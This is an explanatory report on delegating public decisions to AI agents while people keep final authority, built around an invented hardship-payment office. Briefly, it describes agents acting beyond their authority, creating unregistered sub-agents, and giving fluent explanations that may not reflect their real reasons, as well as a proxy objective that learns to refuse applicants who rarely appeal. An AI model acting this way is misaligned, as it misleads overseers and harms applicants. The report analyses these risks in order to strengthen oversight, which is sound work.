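# Delegating Institutional Decisions to Software Agents While Humans Keep Final Authority

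## Authority, legitimacy and delegation to software: the basic ideas

Institutions such as ministries and companies make decisions through officials, who delegate much of the work to subordinates, contractors and, increasingly, software. A software agent is a program that acts for someone else, ranging from a fixed rule engine to an AI model that plans its own steps. The agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and gets its authority from.

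Public offices have run simple programs of this kind for decades. *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), an OECD article written by government officials, reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI. It says the systems are moving from answering questions to pursuing goals, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step. The officials expect real value from this change, but they think the capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

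A human delegate can read a statute and a letter of appointment, and ask a colleague if neither covers the case. Software must have the same information about identity, authority and consent in machine-legible form, meaning that it can read and apply the information without a person interpreting it each time. The question is whether an institution can provide this while people keep the final say and remain accountable for what happens.

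### An invented hardship office

Suppose a statute lets the director of a public office grant hardship payments of up to $2,000 when refusal would be "unreasonable". The director cannot read every application, so she delegates the power to officers. One officer instructs an AI agent to work through the day's applications. That agent calls a second agent to check each applicant's income and a third to send the money. The office can spend up to $50,000 a day, enough for twenty-five maximum payments.

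The sequence of grants of authority, from the statute to the director, then the officer, then the agents, is a delegation chain. It links each payment to the principal under whose authority it is made.

### Authority and capability

Authority is the right to take an action, and capability is the technical means to take it. The payment agent has access to the office's account, so it may well be able to send someone $5,000, even though nobody in the chain has the authority to send that much. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Bucci and Lu point out that accuracy is separate from both. A program may do a task perfectly without the authority to do it, or act within its authority and still do harm because whoever granted that authority set its limits badly. Among people, rules and professional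 norms separate what someone can do from what they may do. In software, somebody has to build that separation through access controls and checks. Without it, the program acts to the limit of what it can do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that a model may contain a great deal of law and still have nothing to indicate whose authority it acts under or which terms bind a particular act.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority*, most theorists hold that the directives of a legitimate authority are "content-independent" reasons, meaning that the duty to follow them comes from who issued them and in what form, whatever they require. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour binds drivers because the proper body enacted it, while a passer-by who recommends 55 imposes no duty, however good the reasons. The entry concerns states and their subjects, but the point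 also applies to the hardship office. An instruction to pay an applicant $800 may be sensible and well written, but its text alone cannot establish that the sender had the right to give it.

In software, authority is usually recorded in a credential, a signed digital record stating who someone is or what they may do. A token is a short-lived credential that a program presents with a request. Two rules limit such grants of authority. Attenuation means that no one in a chain of grants may pass on more authority than they hold, so an officer with a $2,000 limit can give the agent a limit of $2,000 or less. Revocation means withdrawing a grant, so that the system refuses later actions under it. The director may revoke the officer's authority just as a payment is going out. Bucci and Lu consider this conflict unavoidable, and the office has to decide beforehand whether such payments go through.

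Grants of authority carry purposes as well as limits. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains that when the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide how the agency uses it. In the hardship statute, the word "unreasonable" supplies that principle, and it is much harder to write into a credential than the figure "$2,000".

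### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy is the standing that makes a decision rightfully binding on those it affects. Many social scientists instead use the word for people's belief that power is rightful, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* associates with the sociologist Max Weber. This report calls that belief perceived legitimacy, because the two can differ: a public may accept a usurper or reject a fair ruling.

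Good results do not settle either one. The same entry reports the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that a state can impose a perfectly just social order and still be illegitimate, because it imposed that order in the wrong way. Similarly, even if the AI agent picks exactly the applicants an ideal officer would have picked, a refused applicant can still ask what right a program had to refuse her. Philosophers disagree about how much force her question has.

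Social media offers some evidence about perceived legitimacy. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), the platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise but still faced a crisis of acceptance, because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. The parallel with government is imperfect, since a statutory office begins with a public mandate that the platforms never had. An office can also fail because it has a sound mandate but no means of carrying it out. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence".

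Accountability is a narrower concept. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is often the actor's principal, as when a minister answers to parliament, but a court can hold the director to account without having delegated anything to her. Some scholars would count any relationship of reporting and debate as accountability, but Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely providing information.

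He counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the consequences. That power is probably the consequence that matters to someone who should have received $2,000 and did not. Accountability here therefore means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, correct it when a forum requires this, and bear consequences for it.

Under this definition, accountability requires a particular forum to examine the record of a decision and someone to answer to that forum. The hardship agent might log every step it takes, and the log would help a court or an auditor, but Bovens treats transparency only as a prerequisite.

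Long chains of delegation make it hard to say who is responsible for a decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" between the person who stated the original intent and the agent that finally acted, since no one can reasonably expect a user to audit an agent many steps away. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls such gaps "ethics sinks" and attributes them to design decisions, which an organisation can make differently. These gaps are especially serious for public bodies because, according to the 2025 paper, a bureaucracy's democratic legitimacy depends on its ability to attribute responsibility correctly to people who answer to elected officials.

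### How an institution acts

People ordinarily speak of institutions as agents, saying that an office refused or a ministry changed course. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is more than a figure of speech. Social scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, which he takes as a provisional reason to think the goals are real. He defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in light of both. Firms and courts meet this definition, and in List's view some AI systems do too, but a collection of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street does not.

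This test is too easy to pass. If all the officers left and the software kept paying claims under their last instructions, the office would still pass, because it would hold representations of people's incomes, have a goal, and act on it. But nobody could reconsider what it was doing. Institutional agency is therefore a more demanding notion. It is an institution's capacity to form its own purposes, act on them, and revise or reverse what others do in its name. An institution can lose this capacity through authority drift, a gradual change in who determines outcomes in practice, without a formal decision to transfer that power.

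List goes further and suggests that AI systems might, under certain conditions, bear responsibility themselves. Other philosophers reject this. List cites Hakli and Mäkelä, who argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective bodies are morally responsible.

### Legibility

States have long written things down so that a distant reader can act on them. James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), calls this aim legibility. Officials fit complicated local practices, such as customs of naming or landholding, to a standard grid that a central office can record and monitor.

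*The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's short essay for Cato Unbound, describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several neighbouring towns also have a Durham Road. These names work well day to day, but an ambulance dispatcher can't tell from the name alone which Durham Road an injured person is on. On the state's maps the road is Route 77, a number that doesn't show where the road goes but lets the dispatcher identify the right one.

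Sometimes the loss is more serious. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests only by the timber revenue they could yield each year, ignoring fodder, medicines, undergrowth and most animals. They then replanted the forests to suit this measure, with trees of one species and age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century, but then the soil became depleted and growth fell steeply. People also adapt to what the state measures. When France taxed houses by their doors and windows, peasants built houses with as few of them as possible. Scott offers the forest as a cautionary case, so it shows how badly simplification can go, but not how often it does. He also grants that delivering welfare benefits to people with a particular disability requires legibility.

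In the hardship office, the software works from simplified records of both the applicant and its own authority. It records the applicant as an income figure, so a woman whose employer closed last week may still appear with last month's wages. A credential can easily include "may pay up to $2,000", but tends to omit "when refusal would be unreasonable". Bucci and Lu describe the result as a persistent problem, in which a system acts within its technical authorisation but departs from what the person who granted that authorisation meant.

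### What the software does, and what kind of software it is

Software can play three roles in such an office. It can advise, for instance by summarising an application that an officer then decides. It can prepare a decision for a person to sign, drafting the letter and filling in the amount. Or it can decide and act alone, for instance by sending a payment before anyone has checked it.

Bucci and Lu argue that a program exercises authority only when it executes an operation that commits resources or changes something. A program that recommends something influences the decision without exercising authority. Preparation is harder to classify this way, as they partly concede, because programs that filter, rank or route cases shape outcomes without formally deciding them. If the agent ranks three hundred applications and the officer has time to open forty, the ranking has already determined much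 of the outcome before she signs anything. Human review, meaning any arrangement in which a person checks, approves or can overturn what software proposes or has done, is possible in all three roles, so a formal provision for it is weak evidence of who determines the result. The law may classify the roles differently, since some statutes contain a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official.

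The kind of software matters as much as its role. A fixed rule system applies conditions written in advance, such as "if income is below $1,200 a month and the rent is overdue, pay $600." An auditor can read the rule, and the same facts produce the same payment every time. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses its own steps. *Agentic AI* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that there is no universally accepted definition of the term. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed and adapt to changing inputs. It generally uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that split up a task and delegate the parts, as the hardship office's agents do.

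To use a fixed rule system, the office must decide beforehand what "unreasonable" means, as a threshold or a list of circumstances, and people can then read that decision and object to it. If the office uses an AI agent instead, it can leave the word in the instructions, and the agent interprets it case by case as it runs. Engin and colleagues think that systems that plan and adapt in this way begin to resemble a craft rather than a procedure, and that this makes the question of who answers for the decision more urgent.

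Planning at run time also makes limits harder to set, because nobody can fully list in advance the permissions an agent will need without knowing which steps it will choose. An AI agent can also create further agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it can currently do so with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts. The responsible officer, who already could not follow one agent working at machine speed, then has to answer for all of them.

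### Two questions, and the evidence for each

Delegating decisions to software raises two questions. The first is whether people can represent authority faithfully enough for machines to act on it. In the hardship office, this means whether the statute's meaning, including that of "unreasonable", is preserved in the instructions that reach the payment agent. The second is whether people still have the final say in practice. An office could solve one problem without the other. It could set every limit correctly but employ officers who approve whatever appears on the screen, or it could have alert officers but credentials so loose that an agent pays out $50,000 by nine in the morning.

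No single kind of evidence can answer both questions. A mathematical proof can show that, on stated assumptions, no payment above $2,000 will go through, but it cannot show that a given payment was reasonable. Statutes and rulings determine who is legally responsible for a decision, but that may not be the person who made it. We need experiments and the records of real programmes to learn how officers respond to a machine's recommendation, and investigators tend to write up the programmes that went wrong. Surveys measure whether the public sees a decision as legitimate, but judging whether the public is right to accept or refuse it requires argument.

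## Can a decision made by software be legitimate?

Suppose the hardship office's AI agent refuses an application and sends the letter before any officer has looked at the case. The applicant may complain that a program had no right to decide, even if the refusal was correct. Critics of automated government often make this complaint, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that they have largely not engaged with political philosophers' work on legitimacy.

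Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision procedure legitimate. *The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes a purely instrumental view, on which a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it produces good results. On a purely procedural view, it needs virtues of its own, such as letting the people it affects understand it and contribute to it. Danaher prefers a mixture of the two. A court judged only by the accuracy of its verdicts might justify cruelty to witnesses if cruelty produced better evidence. If it were judged only by its procedure, terrible results might be acceptable as long as it treated everyone with respect.

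If the pure instrumentalists are right, the applicant has no valid complaint, and the office need only find out whether the agent or the officers make better decisions. Anyone who disagrees with them has to explain what else the office owes her.

### Opacity and public reasons

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so shape how people can take part in them. His argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at recognising good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a government that coerces people owes them reasons they can follow, and an expert's reasons may be beyond them. Danaher thinks that software raises the same problem, perhaps more sharply:

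1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's scope for doing either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon, which has stocked some warehouses by putting each item wherever there is shelf space and using an algorithm to track it. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find a book without the algorithm's directions. He expects public decisions to go the same way. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and often nobody can say exactly why they produced a given result. Each new program also runs on top of others, so even someone who understood one of them might not understand the outcome.

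The first premise depends on how much understanding people need. Danaher says citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax program uses to pick out likely evaders, though not in extremely fine detail. Knowing only that the program picks them out isn't enough. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2018) require less in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*. They hold that officials can meet demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. The hardship applicant could receive that explanation and still not know why the office refused her.

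A related argument concerns publicity, the principle that public authority must rest on reasons citizens can know. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people have an interest both in being treated as equals by the state and in being able to see that they are. On this view, an office applying a statute to a person's case must have a reason that connects the law and the facts to the outcome, and that person must be able to learn the reason.

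Software trained on past cases may fail the first requirement before the second arises. Suppose it refuses her because her record resembles those of earlier applicants who turned out to have hidden savings. That is a fact about other people, but the test in the statute is whether refusing *her* would be unreasonable. Publishing the whole model would not fix this. A fixed rule system does better because it can give a reason about her case that she can check, such as "your rent is not overdue", although the rule may leave out something that matters. An AI agent built on a language model can write a letter that cites the statute and her circumstances. The letter looks like a public reason, but the office still has to establish that the reasons it gives actually produced the refusal.

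*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) disputes this argument. Volkov holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. Showing that rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore requires some other ground. His objection is strongest when applied to an imagined state that an algorithm governs outright. The hardship office, by contrast, is part of a public body that owes the applicant an explanation whatever tool it uses, and the office may be unable to give her one if its software is opaque.

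Human officials are opaque too. An officer may refuse someone because she is tired or dislikes his accent, and sincerely write that she refused him because his rent was not overdue. Nicholas Caputo notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. Legitimacy therefore can't require knowing what really went on inside the decision-maker, since no human office could meet that requirement.

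Applicants usually want only a reason that the institution will stand behind. If the institution writes that it refused an applicant because she has $3,000 in savings, she can dispute the figure, a tribunal can ask whether savings of that size justify a refusal, and the next applicant with the same savings can demand the same treatment. The institution could adopt a reason that software drafted and accept those consequences. The objection that software is opaque is therefore strongest against systems whose results nobody can turn into such a reason.

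The other reply is that better outcomes matter morally, and Danaher makes much of this case himself. Revenue agencies often lack the staff to find tax evasion hidden across many sets of records, and the lost money would have paid for public services. He also discusses legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation may protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority who benefit from that bias. Danaher does not go as far as endorsing this, because programmers can build bias into software too. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, also stress that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, and they advise administrators to ask whether a proposed tool is likely to outperform what they have now.

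Accuracy is also part of carrying out the law. Suppose officers decide one application in ten wrongly and software decides one in fifty wrongly. With three hundred applications a day, using the software reduces the number of wrong decisions from thirty to six. Someone who rejects the software on procedural grounds has to justify the twenty-four extra errors a day to the people who suffer them. But this comparison is possible only if somebody can tell which decisions were wrong. That is easy enough for an income figure, but people disagree about what is "unreasonable".

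Because the benefits are real, Danaher looks for ways to keep the software while restoring people's part in the decision. He doubts that human review will achieve this. Reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if only specialists can, power passes to them, which is the rule by experts that worried Estlund. Danaher also considers giving citizens their own AI assistants to interpret official systems. He objects that most people would have to rely on others to build the assistants, and that in chess the people who made the best partners for a computer were those willing to defer to it.

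Much of Danaher's complaint applies to modern government in general, because he objects to reliance on specialists, and courts and ministries already depend on experts whom few citizens could cross-examine. He grants this and calls such dependence a compromise that we should escape if we can, which is a reasonable aspiration.

### Software as an instrument

Many lawyers would say that the applicant has misdescribed what happened, because it was the office that refused her, using software to do so. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) give the most detailed defence of this view in *Regulating by Robot*. They conclude that US federal agencies could generally let machine learning make rules and decide cases lawfully, but note that legality is only one standard for judging the practice.

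Coglianese and Lehr begin their argument about delegation with the "intelligible principle" that Congress must give an agency. Courts have accepted principles as loose as acting in the "public interest". A machine-learning system cannot run without an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. They reason that if a vague instruction is good enough, a precise and measurable one must be too.

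The harder question is whether a machine can be given this power. The Supreme Court has condemned handing lawmaking power to private parties as delegation "in its most obnoxious form", and a machine might seem an even stranger recipient. Coglianese and Lehr answer that an algorithm, unlike a private company, has no interests of its own. They add that officials keep control, because they choose the goal and the options, can reject the result and can switch the system off. They also regard the algorithm as a measuring tool. An official who uses a thermometer to decide how cold to store fish delegates nothing to it. In a 2004 case about radio ownership, a federal appeals court allowed the communications regulator to rely on a private firm's measurements of local radio markets because the regulator still decided what served the public interest.

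The comparison with a thermometer works only when people already agree on what to measure. Nobody has a scale for "unreasonable", so to train a system the hardship office must choose a number to stand in for it, such as the share of refusals that a tribunal later overturns. A system that minimises this number could learn to refuse people who rarely appeal, such as those who are ill or do not read English well. The objective would be precise, but pursuing it this way would defeat the statute's purpose. Choosing the objective is a policy decision, and the argument from control succeeds only if an official with the authority to make that decision has made it.

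The claim about control also fits older software better than AI agents. In the rulemaking systems that Coglianese and Lehr imagined in 2017, people would write the possible rules and the algorithm would choose among them. With an AI agent, officials don't specify all the options. Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may only be able to disable or change a very fast system after it has acted, but think this will usually be enough. It may be enough when the office can recover an overpayment, but not when a tenant loses her home while waiting for a correction.

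Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, raises a separate question about hearings. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. Software may help with the second and third. Its developers can test it on known cases and report its error rates before anyone uses it, but this is rarely possible with a new officer. Coglianese and Lehr suggest comparing those rates with ones that courts have already considered. The *Mathews* court accepted a process with an error rate of 3.3 percent, and a later court accepted 4.4 percent. Courts have found rates of around 50 percent too risky, and they agree less about rates in between.

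A test predicts real errors only if the test cases resemble the real ones. The 3.3 percent figure came from reversals on appeal, so it omits wrong decisions that nobody appealed. An earlier ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), also required that people facing the loss of welfare benefits be able to appear in person before the official who decides. Coglianese and Lehr concede that this ruling might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits.

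Under *Mathews*, a hearing is mainly a way to avoid mistakes, so a sufficiently accurate machine reduces the need for one. Someone who believes the state should listen to her before it refuses her will not accept a machine in place of a hearing, however few errors it makes. The case law determines what a US agency may do, but it can't settle which of these views is right.

Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, goes further and suggests that responsible automation might serve democratic accountability better than current practice. The suggestion has some merit, because officers have always balanced wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, mostly out of public view. To give software an objective function, someone must write that trade-off down. Legislators can then see it and object, if the office publishes it and someone is accountable for it.

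### Software as part of a bureaucracy

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson argue that responsibility has to rest with people. They start from Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which hierarchy, written procedure and record-keeping make officials predictable enough for the public to trust them to carry out the law. This works because officials respond to penalties, since they care about their income and promotion and want to stay out of prison. Developers can make a program respond to incentives, but whoever controls the program can just as easily stop it responding, erase its memory or replace it. Some philosophers have proposed deleting programs that misbehave as a sanction, but Schmitz and Bryson see no more value in calling this responsibility than in calling a fly responsible when someone swats it.

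They do not think AI is an ordinary tool either, because it is too general and works too independently. They compare it to the structure of the bureaucracy. A procedure manual shapes thousands of decisions, but nobody holds the manual responsible for them. AI can likewise serve as the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the organisation, extending what officials can do while people set the organisation's direction. On this view, a decision that software helped to produce can be legitimate as long as responsibility for it stays entirely with people who answer to elected officials.

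Their framework has three steps:

1. **Keep clear and just human lines of accountability.** The responsible person must have real discretion as well as something to lose. An officer who has to approve three hundred decisions a day has plenty to lose and no time to exercise discretion. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system she could not steer.
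2. **Make sure that people can verify the results.** Officials need not understand the inside of the model. If a program marks the disputed points in two documents, an official can read the documents and see whether it found them.
3. **Introduce AI only where it harms neither purpose of a bureaucracy.** One purpose is to carry out legislation. The other is stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term.

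In the third step, Schmitz and Bryson raise their most original worry, that replacing many officials with a single system removes a variety of moral outlooks on which stewardship partly depends. When officials differ, one questions an instruction that another would follow. Without that variety, an extreme government could redirect the whole organisation more easily. A supplier might also go bankrupt, or use the office's dependence as leverage. Schmitz and Bryson accept that the two purposes conflict to some degree, but think most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve on one without damaging the other.

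Verification is difficult when the statute is vague. An officer can check an income figure against a payslip, but no document will show her whether a refusal was unreasonable. She has to judge the case herself, so the software saves her little work. The office could have officers decide a random thirty of the day's three hundred cases without seeing the agent's answers. This would show how often officers and software disagree, but the other two hundred and seventy applicants would have only a statistical assurance.

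The comparison with a procedure manual is also open to challenge. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that AI agents function as both institutions and actors, because they shape the setting in which people act and also act within it. An agent, unlike a manual, can decide to ask for another bank statement. Schmitz and Bryson say that AI should not choose between contested policies, but an agent that decides what "unreasonable" means in each case is making small policy choices.

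They could reply that junior officers have always done this and that their superiors correct them. That reply is fair as long as somebody notices the agent's interpretations and has the power to overrule them. But authority can also shift gradually without anyone noticing, so the three steps are more convincing as minimum conditions than as a guarantee. The steps' democratic force also comes from elections. In a company, the same lines of accountability would end with a board or its shareholders, and the company could satisfy the first two steps without any democratic mandate.

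Even in a democracy, a bureaucracy that carries out its instructions perfectly will do so for a government with terrible aims. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge this and suggest that designers may need to test whether a hostile government could quickly turn the system against the constitution.

### Overseeing a delegate that knows more

The people in charge may lack knowledge that is available to the software they are supposed to control. Legislatures and courts have faced a version of this problem for about a century, because agencies understand medicines or power grids better than they do and may also pursue aims of their own. Caputo proposes borrowing the solutions for the use of AI to govern AI, for instance in deciding when a company must test a system for dangerous abilities. An office like the hardship office could ask the same questions.

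One factor in legitimacy is whether the delegation is specific and limited. US courts require Congress to be extremely explicit about what it is delegating on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly reserve some decisions for themselves or supervise them closely, such as decisions about critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI.

A second test is how the decision was made. Judges who cannot tell whether an agency reached the right answer can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave reasons. Those must be its true reasons, not a plausible justification its lawyers thought of later. The people affected should also get notice and a chance to comment, partly because they know things the agency does not. Caputo sees nothing wrong with relying on a more expert delegate if these safeguards are in place. An AI system could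 research and propose a risk threshold, and an accountable person could accept or reject it.

Caputo grants that administrative law does not fit many of the problems of governing AI, though he does not list them. The requirement that agencies give their true reasons is one place where it fits poorly. A language model asked to explain a refusal will write a fluent explanation whether or not it describes what produced the refusal, and the rule against justifications invented after the decision forbids this. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect models' internal workings and monitor their step-by-step reasoning well enough to give more assurance than we get from human agencies. If they succeed, software will have an advantage over human agencies on the point where Danaher criticizes it. Until then, an office that demands reasons from its agent needs separate evidence that those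 reasons produced the decision.

Agencies also consist of people, so a committee can summon an agency's head to explain her actions, and her staff may resign or talk to the press. Administrative law supplements these pressures and would have to provide much more of the accountability without them. Public comment suits rules that will stand for years, and judicial review suits the occasional disputed case, but a software agent may decide hundreds of cases in a morning. The hardship office could invite comment on the agent's instructions, which would restore some public influence over the policy, though not over each decision.

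In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr doubted that courts would reject an agency's decision to use machine learning, partly because courts then deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. They warned that this might change, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference. A federal agency that reads an unclear statute as permitting an AI agent can no longer count on a court to accept its reading.

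Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, which is about individual users, points to a further difference. It sets five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorisation, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, the ability to contest what the agent does, and the preservation of people's practical capacities. Administrative law has close equivalents for the first four but no obvious one for the fifth, perhaps because a legislature that delegates to an agency leaves the expertise with people, who can later advise it, testify against the agency or take over the work. If the hardship office stops deciding cases itself, after some years it may have no staff who know how to decide them.

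### Organisations as agents

In her complaint, the applicant assumes that a person would otherwise have decided her case. Christian List and Philip Pettit give reason to doubt this in *Group Agency* (2011), where they argue that a group agent's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose a panel of three officers may pay an applicant only if her hardship is not her fault and she has no other means of support.

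| | Not her fault? | No other means? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each officer's own views are consistent. Most officers think the applicant meets the first condition, most think she meets the second, and most would refuse her. To act consistently, the panel might vote on each condition separately and let those votes determine the result. It would then pay her, and the decision would be the panel's own, even though two of its three members think she should be refused.

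Institutions were making decisions that did not match any one person's judgement long before they had computers. This makes software delegates less novel than they look. It also weakens any argument that a decision can bind people only if it expresses an individual human's conclusion.

Responsibility is a separate question from legitimacy. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it chooses. They think organised groups can meet these conditions, and that blaming only individuals would sometimes leave nobody responsible for a serious harm.

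But a group meets these conditions through its members. The officers on the panel raise moral considerations, and if their voting rule produced a cruel result, one of them could ask to reopen the case. Penalties also work through people. A fine changes a company's conduct because its owners lose money and its managers fear for their jobs. Someone who agrees with List that AI systems might bear responsibility could reply that developers could train a program to avoid fines just as reliably. Schmitz and Bryson's answer applies here, since whoever controls the program could remove that training the next day.

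List and Pettit's theory therefore gives the applicant a better target for her complaint, because she can hold the office itself responsible for the refusal even if no officer made it and no one can reconstruct the agent's steps. That responsibility is meaningful only if someone in the office has the authority to reopen her case and understands it well enough to reach a different answer.

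## How authority can pass to software without anyone deciding it

The hardship office may begin with an officer who can reopen any case, and she may in effect lose that authority even though she keeps her job and nobody abolishes her powers. Several writers have tried to explain this kind of authority drift with arguments, some supported by historical examples. None of them has measured how common it is, but each argument leads to a prediction that evidence could count against.

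### From officials to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the change in two Dutch agencies. It starts with "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal with the public directly and have real latitude in applying the rules. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had a great deal of latitude. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

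Computers came into use in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step of a process means standardising the steps before it. A letter with fixed wording requires fixed categories of decision, which require a fixed list of facts to collect. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and the officer, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy.

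In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers. A person assessed an application only if the student objected to the result. From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear too, as applicants entered their own data and other agencies' computers supplied the rest. The agency was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff design and maintain the system instead of handling individual cases.

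Dutch police officers used to be able to let speeding drivers off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce a fine if a road sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a central computer began issuing fines from camera records. A missing sign no longer helped the driver, because the law did not permit a reduction and the agency had no way to make one.

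Discretion in both agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decide what a vague term will mean for everyone. The designers of the student grant system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and a court later rejected their interpretation of the rules. Politicians had approved the investments and the rule changes but, according to Bovens and Zouridis, never explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

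The legislature approved the change in the 1986 Act, but officers had by then been accepting the computer's proposals for years, so the Act largely confirmed what had already happened. One could still object that the change was an improvement, given what some officials did with their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis partly agree. They think automation has almost perfected the application of the law, and they want parliament to check the code, the public to have access to it, and hardship clauses for cases that the rules do not fit.

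They also limit their account to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and say that if-then rules are much easier to automate than laws that require officials to weigh interests. A word like "unreasonable" therefore used to protect an officer's discretion, because it was hard to automate. An AI agent that interprets the word removes that protection, and its designers have less control over it than they had over fixed rules.

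If discretion has passed to the software in this way, replacing the hardship officers should hardly affect who gets paid, while a new version of the software could change it immediately. The office could check its records for both patterns.

### More decisions than anyone can check

Authority can also pass to software while the rules and the software stay the same. Suppose the hardship officer has 420 minutes for review each day and needs six minutes to check a case properly, so she can check 70 cases a day. Suppose also that the agent gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, and that she catches 60 percent of the errors in the cases she checks. The scheme then grows from 300 decisions a day to 1,200.

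| | 300 decisions a day | 1,200 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share she can check properly | 23% | 6% |
| Time for each if she approves them all | 84 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Wrong decisions | 6 | 24 |
| Errors she catches in 70 random cases | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Errors that get through | about 5 | about 23 |

She has the same powers and is equally diligent in both columns, but in the second the agent decides nearly everything. Checking all 1,200 cases properly would take eighteen officers, who would still miss about ten of the 24 errors.

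These figures are invented, and the catch rate in particular needs to come from experiments with real reviewers. If the argument is right, the share of decisions that officers overturn should fall as the volume grows, even if the software doesn't improve. But accurate software would also produce a low share. To tell the two explanations apart, the office would have to put known errors in the queue and count how many the officers find.

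The best objection is that no sensible office would choose the cases entirely at random. If a filter sent her 70 cases containing half of the day's errors, she would catch about seven. With random checks, she would see 1,400 cases over twenty working days and find about seventeen errors, which might be enough to reveal that the agent keeps misreading one kind of payslip. Correcting that fault would also fix cases she never opened. A small sample can therefore give her real control, provided she has the power to change how the agent works. However, the filter brings back the problem that Bovens and Zouridis describe, because whoever designs it decides which cases she sees.

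*Delegation Without Living Governance* (Rohde, 2026) argues that the trouble goes beyond a shortage of reviewers, because most governance consists of rules written beforehand and accountability afterwards. That works when institutions can keep pace with what they govern, but the people who write the rules cannot foresee every judgement an AI agent will make while it runs. In Rohde's example, a chief executive sets a strategy and an AI system carries it out through thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews, so the executive's authority becomes nominal. Rohde supports the argument with the law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which Rohde takes to mean that a regulator must be at least as complex and fast as the system it regulates.

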